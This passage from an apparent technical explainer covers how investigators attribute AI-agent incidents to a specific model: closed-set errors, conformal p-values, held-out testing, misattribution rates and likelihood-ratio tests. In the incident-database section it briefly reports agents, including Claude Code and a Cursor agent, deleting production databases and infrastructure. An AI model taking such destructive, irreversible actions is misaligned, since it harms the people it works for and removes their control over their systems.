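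If the investigator also has 20 traces from outside sources, and the method gives each of them 99% confidence, answering every case produces 30.6 wrong names out of 120, or 26%. Answering only the 99% cases produces 20.6 out of 80, also 26%. The investigator has declined a third of the cases without lowering the error rate. If the method had given the outside traces 50%, the strict threshold would have rejected them all.

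### The missing term

The correct probability that listed system k produced a trace x has to allow for outside sources:

P(k | x) = πₖ fₖ(x) / (π₁ f₁(x) + π₂ f₂(x) + … + π₀ f₀(x))

Here πₖ is the probability, before examining the trace, that system k is the source, and fₖ(x) is the likelihood of such a trace if it is. The last term combines the same two quantities for all outside sources together. A closed-set method omits this term, which amounts to assuming that π₀, the prior probability of an outside source, is zero.

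Suppose Birch and Cedar are the only listed models. Each has a prior probability of 0.35, which leaves 0.3 for outside sources. Set Birch's likelihood at 1 and measure the others relative to it, so that Cedar's is 0.02. The closed-set probability for Birch is

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.35 × 0.02) = 0.35 / 0.357 = 98%

If outside sources produce such a trace a tenth as often as Birch does, the probability becomes

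0.35 / (0.357 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.387 = 90%

If they produce it half as often, it becomes

0.35 / (0.357 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.507 = 69%

The trace, Birch and Cedar are the same in each of these calculations. With a 90% threshold, the investigator should name Birch if the outside likelihood is below about 0.106 and decline if it is above that. The decision therefore depends on the outside likelihood, which the investigator can't measure directly because that would require traces from unlisted systems.

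The number is the average chance that an outside system would produce such a trace, weighted by how likely each system is to be responsible. If one outside case in ten comes from a private fine-tune that behaves just like Birch, and the other nine come from models that almost never produce such a trace, the average is about 0.1. If half of outside cases come from near-copies of Birch, it is about 0.5. The number therefore depends on how common Birch's close relatives are among the systems missing from the list. For a popular open-weight family, 0.5 is more plausible than 0.1.

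Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for deciding when to decline if outside sources are possible. The rule adds the chance that a listed system other than the one named is the source to the ratio of the outside likelihood to the overall likelihood under the listed systems. A higher total favors declining. Each term is weighted according to how serious that kind of mistake is. If accepting an outside source carries no penalty, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

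They also showed that a threshold on the closed-set probability can do arbitrarily badly. If Birch and Cedar explain a trace equally well, the closed-set probability is 50% for each, whether the chance of an outside source is 1% or 99%. A threshold therefore treats the two situations the same, although an investigator should respond to them very differently.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (*SCOD*, 2024) reached a rule of the same form and proved that no method can learn it in general from examples of listed systems alone. This extends the impossibility result of Fang and colleagues to methods that must also name the source. Franc and colleagues address the problem by adding unlabelled examples from real use, which include some outside cases. Suppose one kind of trace makes up 1% of the recordings from listed systems but 3% of a website's agent traffic. If the listed systems appear in the traffic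 in the same proportions as in the recordings, they can account for at most a third of those traces, so at least two thirds come from outside.

A busy website could use this method to estimate the missing term for common visitors. The method is much less useful for a one-off incident, because the system responsible may never have appeared in the traffic before.

### What a conformal p-value guarantees

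Conformal methods give a statistical guarantee without estimating any of these likelihoods. They can turn almost any measure of how unusual a trace is into a test of whether it came from Birch. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure.

The investigator divides Birch's recorded traces into two groups and uses one group to build the measure of strangeness. The investigator then scores the n traces in the other group, called the calibration set, and scores the new trace in the same way. The p-value is

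p = (1 + number of calibration traces at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

Two of the 99 calibration traces are at least as strange as the new one, so p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. The investigator therefore rejects Birch as the source at the 5% level.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the traces carries no information. If Birch produced the new trace under the same conditions as the other 99, the new trace is equally likely to have any rank in strangeness from 1 to 100. The test rejects Birch only if the new trace is among the five strangest, so the chance of wrongly rejecting Birch is at most 5%, even if the measure of strangeness is poor.

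The calculation doesn't involve any other system, so it can't limit how often another system's traces pass. If Alder's traces look exactly like Birch's, they will pass 95% of the time, just as Birch's own do. If they look even more typical of Birch than Birch's own, they may pass every time. Among the browsing agents, Seed-2.0-Lite was unlisted but looked more familiar than the listed models. A p-value of 0.60 therefore means only that 60% of the ranked traces, counting the new one, were at least as strange as the new one, not that there is a 60% chance that Birch was responsible.

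The 5% limit is also an average over all the calibration sets that the investigator might have collected. With a particular set of 99 traces, the true rate of wrongful rejection will usually be between 2% and 9%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that keep the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the stricter test may miss more outside sources. With n calibration traces, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an investigator with fewer than 19 traces can never reject Birch at the 5% level.

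Some conformal methods control a "false discovery rate" across many cases. In work such as *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026), controlling this rate does not limit false blame. A discovery there is a trace that the method declares to be new, so a false discovery is a trace from a listed system that the method wrongly rejected. The method could keep this rate low while blaming Birch for most of Alder's traces.

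### Several listed systems

With several candidates, the investigator can calculate a p-value for each and keep every system that the test doesn't reject. *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simplified Mahalanobis distance. If one system remains, the method attributes the trace to it. If several remain, the answer is ambiguous, and if none remain, the method classifies the trace as an outlier.

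At the 5% level, if any listed system is the true source, the method is guaranteed to keep it in the set at least 95% of the time. Strictly, this guarantee applies to a version that knows each system's true average and spread, which the practical version only estimates. The method does not guarantee an empty set when the source is not on the list.

A method that can decline to answer may still give a wrong label when the true source is missing from its list. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) classifies the spectra of short-lived astronomical events such as supernovae. At the 10% level, its conformal method gave a single label to 89% of spectra from known classes. It also gave a single label, necessarily wrong, to 77.5% of spectra from classes missing from its list. At the 20% level, which rejects candidates more readily, it returned an empty set for 40% of the spectra from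 missing classes.

The guarantee can also fail when the true source is on the list. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier on financial texts by seven language models and by people. A conformal method set at the 5% level then named a source only when exactly one remained. Armstrong tested it on the models' original texts and on versions that another language model had rewritten:

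| Text | Method gave one name | Method gave one wrong name | Share of single names that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Translated and translated back | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Paraphrased | 5.8% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 4.5% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 54.7% | 40.8% | 75% |

Rewritten texts break exchangeability because the method was calibrated only on originals. The method rightly declined to name a source for nearly all texts that had been paraphrased or rewritten to hide their source. When texts were rewritten to imitate company filings, the method named a source for more than half of them and was wrong about three quarters of those. It attributed 86% of the worst-affected model's texts to the same wrong source. Investigators therefore can't assume that a method will decline to answer when the evidence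 is unusual.

### Guarantees that include unseen sources

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address unseen sources in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. They first show that if half of new cases come from sources that aren't in the data, ordinary conformal sets can contain the right answer at most half the time, even if the method is designed to achieve 90%.

One solution is to allow the set of possible sources to include a "joker" that stands for every source not yet seen. Whether to include it depends on how many sources have appeared exactly once. If many have, another new source is likely. This idea comes from Good and Turing's work on estimating how many species remain undiscovered. Suppose an investigator has 199 solved incidents, and 19 systems were each responsible for just one. The simplest version of the p-value for "this source is new" is (19 + 1)/(199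 + 1), or 0.10. A more powerful version also takes into account whether the new trace resembles those from the systems that appeared once.

The method then divides its permitted error among three mistakes. With a total of 10%, it might allow 6% for dropping the true system from the listed names, 3% for leaving out the joker when the source is new, and 1% for answering with the joker alone when the source is listed. The chance of making any of these mistakes is at most the sum of these limits, so at least 90% of the time the set contains the true system or, if the source is new, the joker.

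Unlike the p-values of Bates and colleagues, this does limit false acceptance, but only as a share of all cases. If 30% of incidents have new sources, the 3% allowance means that the method leaves out the joker in at most a tenth of those incidents. If only 3% have new sources, the method could leave out the joker in all of them and still stay within the allowance. In some simulations by Xie and colleagues, new sources were rare enough that the sets never included the joker.

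The promise also holds only across all cases together, not separately for those where the method gives a single name. It allows 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If the method gives one listed name and no joker in only 200 of those cases, all 100 mistakes could be among them, and half of those names would be wrong.

In tests on photographs of celebrities' faces, the method reached its 80% target even when many of the people were new, while the ordinary method fell short. The version that did best sets its error allowances from the data. Experiments and results for very large samples support this version, while the exact guarantee applies to a version with fixed allowances.

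The biggest obstacle for incident investigators is satisfying the exchangeability assumption, which here must hold for the sources as well as the traces. Past incidents must be a fair sample of future ones, including in how often a new system appears. New model releases make that doubtful, and solved incidents probably over-represent systems that are easy to identify.

A deliberately compiled reference set is even less suitable. Suppose an investigator records 100 traces from each of 14 models. No model appears exactly once, so the p-value for a new source is 1/1,401, and the method will almost never include the joker. This result comes from the investigator's choice of how many traces to collect and is not evidence of how many systems are missing.

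### Setting a threshold with held-out systems

No calculation on listed systems can limit false acceptance, so an investigator has to test the method on systems missing from its list. The investigator removes a whole system, retrains the method without it, and counts how many of the removed system's traces the method attributes to another system. Setting aside a few traces from every system isn't enough, because the method will still have learned what each system's traces look like.

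The choice of systems to remove can change the result a lot. When Armstrong left out each of the seven models in turn, the AUROC for recognising the missing one ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. For five other models not used in development, it was at least 0.97 each. A tester who had used only those five would have missed the hardest case. Three of the five came from families already on the list, so models related to a listed one aren't always hard to reject. But the fine-tuned image generators were often very hard to reject, so testers should include close relatives and measure each one.

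In an invented example, an investigator tests three thresholds on three systems, leaving out each in turn:

| Threshold | Listed traces named correctly | False acceptance: unrelated model | False acceptance: newer Birch | False acceptance: fine-tune of Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 4% | 35% | 80% |
| 95% | 81% | 1% | 12% | 72% |
| 99% | 55% | 0% | 5% | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% is probably worthwhile, because it removes most of the false blame caused by the newer version and lowers the share of correct answers by only 12 percentage points. No threshold here prevents the false blame caused by the fine-tune. The average false acceptance rate at 95% is 28%, but none of the three systems has a rate close to that, so the investigator should report all three rates. The investigator should, at most, attribute a matching trace to "Birch or a close derivative".

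Real averages can be just as misleading. The image classifier of Livne and colleagues accepted nearly every image from some unlisted generators and almost none from others. They chose its threshold to accept 95% of listed cases, so it takes no account of unlisted sources.

The final error rates should be measured on different systems from those used to choose the threshold, since the threshold will have been picked to suit those systems. LIDAR kept separate unlisted models for its final test. The held-out traces should also resemble the evidence in the case. If the incident involves a rewritten message or a compressed image, the tests should too.

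The number of traces and the number of systems both limit what such a test can establish. If a method rejects all 30 traces from a held-out system, its true false acceptance rate for that system could still be nearly 10%. Collecting 3,000 traces would give a much more precise estimate for that system, but no information about the next one. The reasoning behind conformal p-values can be applied here to whole systems instead of traces. Suppose an investigator has tested nine held-out systems, and the true source is an outside system drawn from the same pool and tested in the same way. The chance that its false acceptance rate is higher than all nine of theirs is at most one in ten. With only three held-out systems, it is at most one in four. If the pool contains only well-known commercial models, neither figure applies to a private fine-tune.

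Similarly, face recognition tests by the US standards agency NIST separately report how often a search wrongly matches someone who isn't in the database and how often it misses someone who is. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) warns that thresholds in face recognition systems can be sensitive to changes in image quality and in who is enrolled. The same probably applies to a reference set of AI systems. Adding a new version of Birch creates another system that an outside trace could wrongly match, so the investigator should repeat the held-out tests whenever the list changes.

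## How often will the named system be the wrong one?

No published study appears to have measured how often real investigations name the wrong AI system. Such a study would need many investigations in which the true source later became known from other evidence, and the companies holding that evidence rarely share it. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public incident databases contain only publicly reported or voluntarily submitted incidents, and outsiders can't analyse developers' private records.

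An investigator can estimate the misattribution rate from a method's test results and a guess at how often the true source is not among the known candidates. The guess affects the estimate at least as much as the test results do.

### Combining the error rates

Let u be the share of cases with an outside source and f the false acceptance rate. Among cases with a listed source, let a be the share that the method names correctly and e the share that it names wrongly. It rejects the rest. The misattribution rate is then:

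[u·f + (1 − u)·e] / [u·f + (1 − u)(a + e)]

Suppose that when the true source is on the list, the method names the right system 85% of the time (a) and a wrong one 10% of the time (e), and that when the source is not on the list, it still names a listed system 40% of the time (f). In 1,000 cases, half of them with an unlisted source, it names the right system 425 times. It names a wrong one 50 times when the source is listed and 200 times when it isn't, so 250 of the 675 names it gives, or 37%, are wrong.

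The table compares this method with one that never rejects and is right about 90% of listed cases:

| Share of cases with an outside source | Misattribution rate with rejection | Without rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 30% | 24% | 37% |
| 50% | 37% | 55% |
| 70% | 55% | 73% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% |

Only the mix of cases differs between rows. A developer who tested only on listed systems would get the results in the first row. Rejection slightly raises the rate in that row because, in this example, the only listed cases the method rejects are ones it would otherwise have named correctly.

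Dividing the wrong names by the right ones separates the two sources of error:

wrong names / right names = [u / (1 − u)] × (f / a) + e / a

The first term covers errors on cases with an outside source, and the second covers confusion between listed systems. With these numbers, the first is larger whenever more than 20% of cases have an outside source. At a 50% outside share, halving f lowers the misattribution rate from 37% to 26%, while turning half of the confusions between listed systems into correct names lowers it only to 33%. At a 10% outside share, correcting half of the confusions helps more, lowering the rate from 15% to 9%, compared with 13% for halving f. Developers should therefore work on rejection if they expect many outside sources, and on telling the listed systems apart if they expect few.

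All these rates are averages over every name the method gives. The rate for one particular system can be much higher, as in the earlier example of Birch and its unlisted relative. The probability in a single case also depends on the trace.

### Using measured error rates

Few studies report all the numbers in the formula, but their results often limit what the missing ones can be. The image classifier of Livne and colleagues accepted 95% of images from listed generators and about 48% of those from unlisted ones. When it had to name a generator for every image from a listed one, it was wrong 4.2% of the time. The threshold may have rejected anywhere from none to all of those mistakes, so e is between 0 and 4.2%, and a is 95% minus e.

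The same reasoning applies to two other methods. *DNA*, the image method that looks for the family first, falsely accepted 6.3% of images from unlisted sources and named the exact model for 89% of images from listed ones. Its e must be between 3% and 11%, because it found the right family but the wrong model for 3% of images and failed to name the exact model for 11%. LIDAR, which gives coding agents set tasks, falsely accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unlisted sources and correctly named the source of 71% to 76% of samples from listed ones. Its e is probably no higher than 9%, its worst error rate when it had to name a model.

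*Known By Their Actions* gives no false acceptance rate for browsing agents, so the calculation below uses the earlier bell-curve estimates of about 59% where rejection worked best and 90% at a more typical AUROC of 0.60. It also assumes that the classifier correctly identifies about 75% of sessions from listed models when it must name a model (close to its average F1), and that it accepts 95% of all sessions from listed models.

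These are calculated misattribution rates, not measured ones:

| Method | False acceptance rate | 10% outside sources | 50% outside sources | 90% outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DNA*, images | 6% | 4–12% | 9–16% | 40–43% |
| LIDAR, set coding tasks | 12–15% | 2–13% | 14–25% | 59–67% |
| Livne and colleagues, images | 48% | 5–10% | 34–37% | 82–83% |
| *Known By Their Actions*, browsing | 59–90%, estimated | 26–33% | 51–62% | 88–92% |

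When half of the cases have an outside source, the calculated rate therefore runs from 9% to 62%. The lowest figures come from the most favourable tests, since half of *DNA*'s unknown images were real photographs and LIDAR's users choose what the agent does. The bottom two rows are probably closer to what an investigator would face, but they are still based on familiar conditions. An unknown harness or a badly compressed image would also make it harder to identify a source that is on the list.

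Rejection barely reduces misattribution for browsing agents. If half the sessions came from systems outside the candidate list, a classifier that correctly identified 75% of the sessions from listed systems would name the wrong system about 63% of the time without rejection. With rejection at an AUROC of 0.60, 59% to 62% of the names it gave would be wrong.

A stricter threshold can help if the method is good at rejecting outside samples. LIDAR's stricter setting falsely accepted only 2.5% of them, which would lower its misattribution rate to between 4% and 16% if half of all samples came from outside the list. However, that setting correctly named the source of only 59% of the listed samples.

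The false acceptance rate also depends on which outside sources are common. If half of all images came from a single unlisted generator and the rest from listed ones, Livne and colleagues' classifier would have a misattribution rate of 1% to 5% if the unlisted generator were Imagen 4, and 51% to 53% if it were DALL·E 3. The 48% average weights each generator by how often the researchers left it off the list, not by how many of its images are in circulation.

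### "Unknown" in incident databases

The hardest number to find is the share of incidents whose true source is not among the known candidates. One tempting figure comes from MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*, an undated page of MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which lists the developer as unknown in "almost a half" of reported incidents. The tracker's newer overview, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents but doesn't update that figure.

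Other counts give very different results. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, the source of MIT's data. Both the developer and the deployer (whoever was responsible for the system in use) were unknown in only 9.4% of them, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases into 9,001 incidents. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer. Those 1,706 make up 19% of the whole collection, and the overall share without a name is higher if any other kinds of incident also lack one.

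These figures differ partly because they measure different things. MIT's figure includes incidents without a known developer, even if the deployer is known. The 9.4% includes only incidents where both are unknown, and the 45% covers only malicious use. The databases also differ in what they collect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news reports, held 9,218.

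None of these figures estimates u, because "unknown" means only that the available reports don't name the developer. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Unknown large language model* page includes the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, whose perpetrators reportedly used an unnamed chatbot to research explosives. Records include the chatbot's responses, so whoever obtained them may well know which chatbot it was, and it could easily be one that every investigator would list as a candidate.

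The label can even appear beside a known name. One incident on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown AI developers* page, about scammers impersonating small businesses, also lists OpenAI as a developer. Conversely, the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion has a known developer, but no outsider could have enrolled it. The outside share could therefore be higher or lower than the share of incidents with an unknown developer.

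Incident databases also include many cases that never needed an investigator to identify the source. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists seven failures of agents and workflow software among the incidents added from February to April 2026. Six entries name the product or agent. In one, Claude Code reportedly deleted a company's infrastructure and database, and in another, a Cursor agent deleted a production database. In cases like these, the victims knew the product because they were using it. In the seventh, the matplotlib case, a stranger's agent acted on somebody else's project, and nobody identified its model. Investigators are much more likely to receive cases like the seventh, so the share of unknown sources could be far lower among all recorded incidents than among the cases investigators receive.

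Recorded incidents aren't a fair sample of all incidents. Richards and colleagues note that the database relies on news reports, which are almost all in English and favour surprising or controversial events. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

MIT's labels are another source of uncertainty because the tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) compared several models' classifications of ten incidents with those of two expert reviewers. The comparison covered categories such as severity, cause and type of risk, but not the developer's identity.

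### From model usage to the outside share

Counting models gives far too high an estimate of the outside share. Livne and colleagues describe a few dozen to a few hundred base models for images, with hundreds of thousands of published variants. A reference set of 100 systems would contain less than 0.1% of them, which would put the outside share above 99.9% if all were used equally. But most variants probably get very little use, and the survey of exposed Ollama machines found that most ran models from a few popular families.

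Usage is a better starting point, but it needs two adjustments. The first is for how often each kind of system causes incidents. Suppose that listed systems account for 80% of usage and outside ones for 20%. If both cause incidents equally often for the same amount of use, the outside share is 20%. If outside systems cause them three times as often, it is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 43%

If private models cause incidents a third as often, the rate is 8%. It could be higher, because an operator planning an attack may prefer a private model without safeguards or provider logs. It could also be lower, because many private fine-tunes do narrow jobs inside one company and never interact with anyone else's systems.

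The second adjustment accounts for cases that other evidence has already solved. Suppose that 80 of 100 incidents come from listed systems and 20 from outside ones. Provider logs identify the source in 60 of the listed cases but only 4 of the outside ones, because many outside systems are self-hosted. That leaves 20 listed and 16 outside cases to identify by fingerprint, so 44% of the remaining cases come from outside systems. With the error rates from the first example, the misattribution rate would be 33%, compared with 19% if the investigator had used fingerprints on all 100 incidents.

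The usage figures are also uncertain. A hosting company can count requests to its own models, but it can't see models running on other people's machines, and those models are among the most likely to be missing from the list. An investigator should therefore try a range of values for u.

### Using the rejection rate

An investigator with many cases can also estimate u from how often the method rejects. Let R be the share of all cases that it rejects, and q the share of listed cases that it rejects. Since R = u(1 − f) + (1 − u)q, the outside share is

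u = (R − q) / (1 − f − q)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the method rejects 5% of listed cases, falsely accepts 40% of outside cases, and rejects 27% of the investigator's cases. The estimated outside share is then 0.22/0.55, or 40%, and the misattribution rate is 30% with the earlier values of a and e.

The estimate is accurate only if the false acceptance rate, f, is accurate. If the outside sources in these cases are harder to reject than those in the test, so that f is really 60%, the same rejection rate implies an outside share of 63% and a misattribution rate of 57%. The investigator would see the same results in both situations.

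A method that is bad at rejecting outside sources reveals almost nothing about u. If it rejects 5% of listed cases and 10% of outside ones, as at the typical AUROC for browsing agents, its overall rejection rate must lie between 5% and 10% whatever the mix. In 100 cases, it would reject about five if every source were listed and about ten if none were, and that difference could easily be chance. Estimating u from the rejection rate also requires the method to reject listed cases as often in real incidents as it did in testing. A batch of compressed images or translated texts could raise the rejection rate even if every source were on the list.

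### The Good–Turing estimate

Solved cases offer another way to estimate how often a new source will appear. Suppose an investigator has 40 of them. One system was responsible for ten cases, another for six and another for four. Four more systems were responsible for two cases each, and twelve for just one each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case has a source not seen before is the number of sources seen once divided by the number of cases:

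12 / 40 = 30%

An investigator can see why by removing each of the 40 solved cases in turn and checking whether its source appears among the other 39. The source will be missing 12 times, once for each system with a single case. If the next real case resembles the past ones, the chance that its source is new should be about 12 in 40.

Forty cases give only a rough estimate. A standard large-sample approximation, which also uses the number of sources seen twice, gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The true chance could plausibly be between 10% and 50%, which corresponds to a misattribution rate of 15% to 37% in the first table.

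The 30% is also the chance that the source is missing from the solved cases, which may differ from the chance that it is missing from the reference set. An investigator who enrols only the 19 systems found so far can use 30% as u. If the reference set also includes popular models that have not yet appeared in a case, u should be lower. It will be higher if the investigator cannot enrol some of the 19, for example because the developer has withdrawn them.

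#### Why solved cases mislead

Solved cases probably contain too few outside sources, because incidents with an outside source are harder to solve. Suppose that 80 of 200 incidents have an outside source, so u is 40%. Investigators solve 40 of the 120 listed cases but only 4 of the 80 outside ones, so outside sources make up 4 of the 44 solved cases, or 9%. With the earlier error rates, putting 9% into the formula gives a misattribution rate of about 14%, when the true rate is 30%.

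A fingerprinting method can only name systems on its list. If investigators counted a case as solved because the method named a system, every solved case would appear to have a listed source. To estimate how often the source is unlisted, investigators should count only cases they solved with independent evidence, such as matching records or configuration files, and should record whether the source was on the list when the case began.

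Publicity may create the opposite bias. An attack by a secret prototype is more newsworthy than one by a well-known public model, so published cases could over-represent sources outside the known candidates. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

An investigator also can't predict from past cases whether a developer will soon release a popular model. After such a release, the share of incidents caused by systems outside the candidate set could jump until the investigator adds the new model to the set.

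### Longer lists

Enrolling more systems lowers the share of traces that come from unenrolled ones, but it also gives each of those traces more chances to match an enrolled system by mistake. If each comparison has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1.5% for 15 systems, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Real comparisons are not independent. If the 1,000 systems were all near-copies of one model, an outside trace would usually match either all of them or none, so the chance of at least one false match could be close to 0.1%. If instead each trace that matched anything matched only one system, the chance could approach 100%. An investigator should therefore measure the false acceptance rate for the whole list rather than calculate it from the rate for one comparison.

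To keep the overall false acceptance rate at 5% across 1,000 independent comparisons, the chance of a false match in each would have to be about 1 in 19,500. Even with no false matches, a tester would need nearly 60,000 independent comparisons to be 95% confident that the chance was that low.

The value of a longer list depends on how much it lowers the outside share. With the earlier values of 85% for a and 10% for e, the misattribution rate is 12% for a list of 15 systems and a 50% outside share. With 1,000 systems and the same outside share, it is 46%. If the longer list reduces the outside share to 10%, the rate is 17%, still higher than with the short list. The longer list produces more correct names because it includes the true source far more often, but each name is slightly less reliable. The real result would probably be worse, since e also tends to rise when there are more systems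 to confuse.

The browsing agents show this last effect. In *Known By Their Actions*, macro-F1 on one set of Wikipedia questions was 0.88 with six candidate models, 0.81 with ten and 0.78 with fourteen. But an investigator with the longer list can still name the right model much more often. Suppose twenty models are equally likely to be the source, the investigator always names a model on the list, and macro-F1 roughly equals accuracy. With six candidates, the true source is on the list 30% of the time, and the investigator names the right model in 26% of all cases. With fourteen, those figures rise to 70% and 55%.

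So it makes sense to enrol every system with a realistic chance of being responsible, but adding thousands of obscure variants may do more harm than good. The extra candidates should add little computing time. Livne and colleagues found that a version of their network with 10,000 possible answers took only 1.7% longer to run than a version with one, although they tested untrained networks and did not measure accuracy. Collecting the examples takes more effort. For *Known By Their Actions*, gathering the main recordings took about three days, and access to the five commercially hosted models cost $2,890.

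### What happened with face searches

Police have used large face databases for years to help identify suspects. A search compares a suspect's photograph with every face in the database and ranks the closest matches. If the software always returns the top few, it will return somebody even when the suspect is not in the database.

In NIST's tests, the equivalent of f is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one person above the threshold. A system with no threshold always returns a list of candidates, so this rate is 100%. That makes f equal to 1 in the formula unless the person reviewing the candidates rejects them all.

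That review is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the software picked the candidates for their resemblance to the suspect. An officer who finds the top match similar has mostly confirmed that the search worked as designed. The same applies to an investigator who rereads a trace after a classifier has named Birch and notices that it sounds like Birch.

Wrongful arrests show that human reviewers can miss these mistakes. Richards and colleagues describe how the Detroit police's use of face recognition changed after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Atherton reports that, more recently, an apparent face-recognition error led police to arrest a Tennessee woman over a fraud in North Dakota. She reportedly spent months in jail.

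These cases are good evidence of what can go wrong when people treat a search result as an identification, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody has published the total number of comparable searches alongside the number of wrongful arrests. They also don't establish that the arrests happened because the real offender was missing from the database. The offender may have been in it but ranked below an innocent person, which would count towards e and not f.

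The comparison may even be too favourable to AI investigations. A wrongly arrested person knows about the accusation and has every reason to challenge it, perhaps with an alibi. A wrongly named model holds no record of where it has run, and if it is an open-weight model that anyone can run, its developer may have no logs to disprove the claim either. Some wrong names could therefore stay on record indefinitely, and anyone who later counted them as solved cases would underestimate the misattribution rate.

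## What can confirm or clear a suspected system?

An investigator who suspects a particular system needs evidence beyond whatever raised the suspicion, whether that was a classifier's answer or an anonymous tip. A statistical test of the suspected model can provide some. The model's provider or the agent's operator may also still have records, which are usually more specific.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

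Suppose a tip has led the wholesaler's investigator to the price-comparison firm, which uses the June version of Alder. As before, the two hypotheses are that Alder June produced the requests and that something else did. The null hypothesis is the one the investigator keeps unless the evidence contradicts it. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and keeping a false one is a Type II error.

The choice of null hypothesis matters because a test usually sets a firm limit only on Type I errors, which are wrongful rejections of the null. If the null is "Alder June did it", a 5% limit applies to wrongly clearing Alder June. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* reverses the hypotheses, on the principle that a suspect is innocent until proven guilty, so its limit applies to false accusations. That is the better choice before accusing anyone, but the limit is harder to achieve because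 an investigator can collect examples from Alder June, while "something else" covers every other model and every person.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over the other:

LR = P(evidence if Alder June did it) / P(evidence if something else did)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the agent retried failed requests in a pattern that appears in 30% of Alder June's sessions and 1% of sessions from unrelated models, so the ratio is 30. If the tip had made Alder June 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4, the retry pattern raises the odds to 30 to 4, or 88%.

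That calculation assumes that all the alternatives are unrelated models. Suppose there is a 20% chance that "something else" is Alder's May version or a private fine-tune of Alder, and that these show the pattern as often as Alder June does. The bottom of the ratio becomes 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or 6.8%. The ratio falls to 4.4 and the probability to 52%. A likelihood ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the investigator says which alternatives it covers.

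Investigators can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. An agent's stated name and its writing style may not be independent, because training on Claude's outputs can teach a model both to call itself Claude and to write like Claude.

A ratio below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. Some evidence clears a suspect whatever the alternatives are, because it makes the top of the ratio zero. If the requests arrived before Alder's developer had finished training the June version, or while the only service that hosts it was down, Alder June didn't send them. An investigator should look for this kind of alibi first, because it is easy to check and doesn't require a list of other systems.

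### Testing a single text

The training-free test measures how improbable a text is under the suspected model. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the test averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 2.

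When the investigator can name all the alternatives, the test calculates this average for each model and attributes the text to the suspect if the suspect has the lowest average. In the experiments, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen each continued 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages, and each model took a turn as the suspect. The test wrongly attributed text to the suspect at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of the suspect's own texts, except when the suspect was Llama 3, when it missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts.

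The presence of Llama 2, a close relative, among the alternatives is probably only part of the reason for these misses, although the paper gives it as the explanation. Llama 3 was the only model whose news texts the test missed, so all the false accusations on news must have involved its texts. Llama 2 and Falcon had the same false accusation rate, 2%, which suggests that the test attributed about as many of Llama 3's texts to Falcon, an unrelated model, as to Llama 2.

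A second version of the test doesn't require the investigator to name the alternatives. It compares the text's average surprise with the surprise the model's own probabilities predict at each point. If the model wrote the text, the two figures should be close, so the test attributes the text to the model when they differ by no more than a tolerance t. For small tolerances, the chance of missing one of the model's own texts is at most

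2 × exp(−N × (t / (c log K))²)

where N is the number of tokens in the text, K is the size of the model's vocabulary and c is about 8.2. The limit shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, but it starts out very loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, guaranteeing a miss rate of 5% takes about 130,000 tokens, which is more than an average book in *MULTIGHOSTBENCH*.

The limit on false accusations also holds only if texts from any other source differ from the suspected model's own by some minimum amount on this measure. A lightly fine-tuned version of that model could easily fail this condition.

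In practice the test did far better than the formula guarantees. On 300-token texts, with false accusations held to 1%, it correctly identified at least 90% of the model's texts in eight of nine combinations of model and type of writing, and 72% in the ninth. The other source in these experiments was always a person, so the results are good evidence that the test can distinguish Llama 3 from a human author, but almost none that it can distinguish Llama 3 from Llama 3.1.

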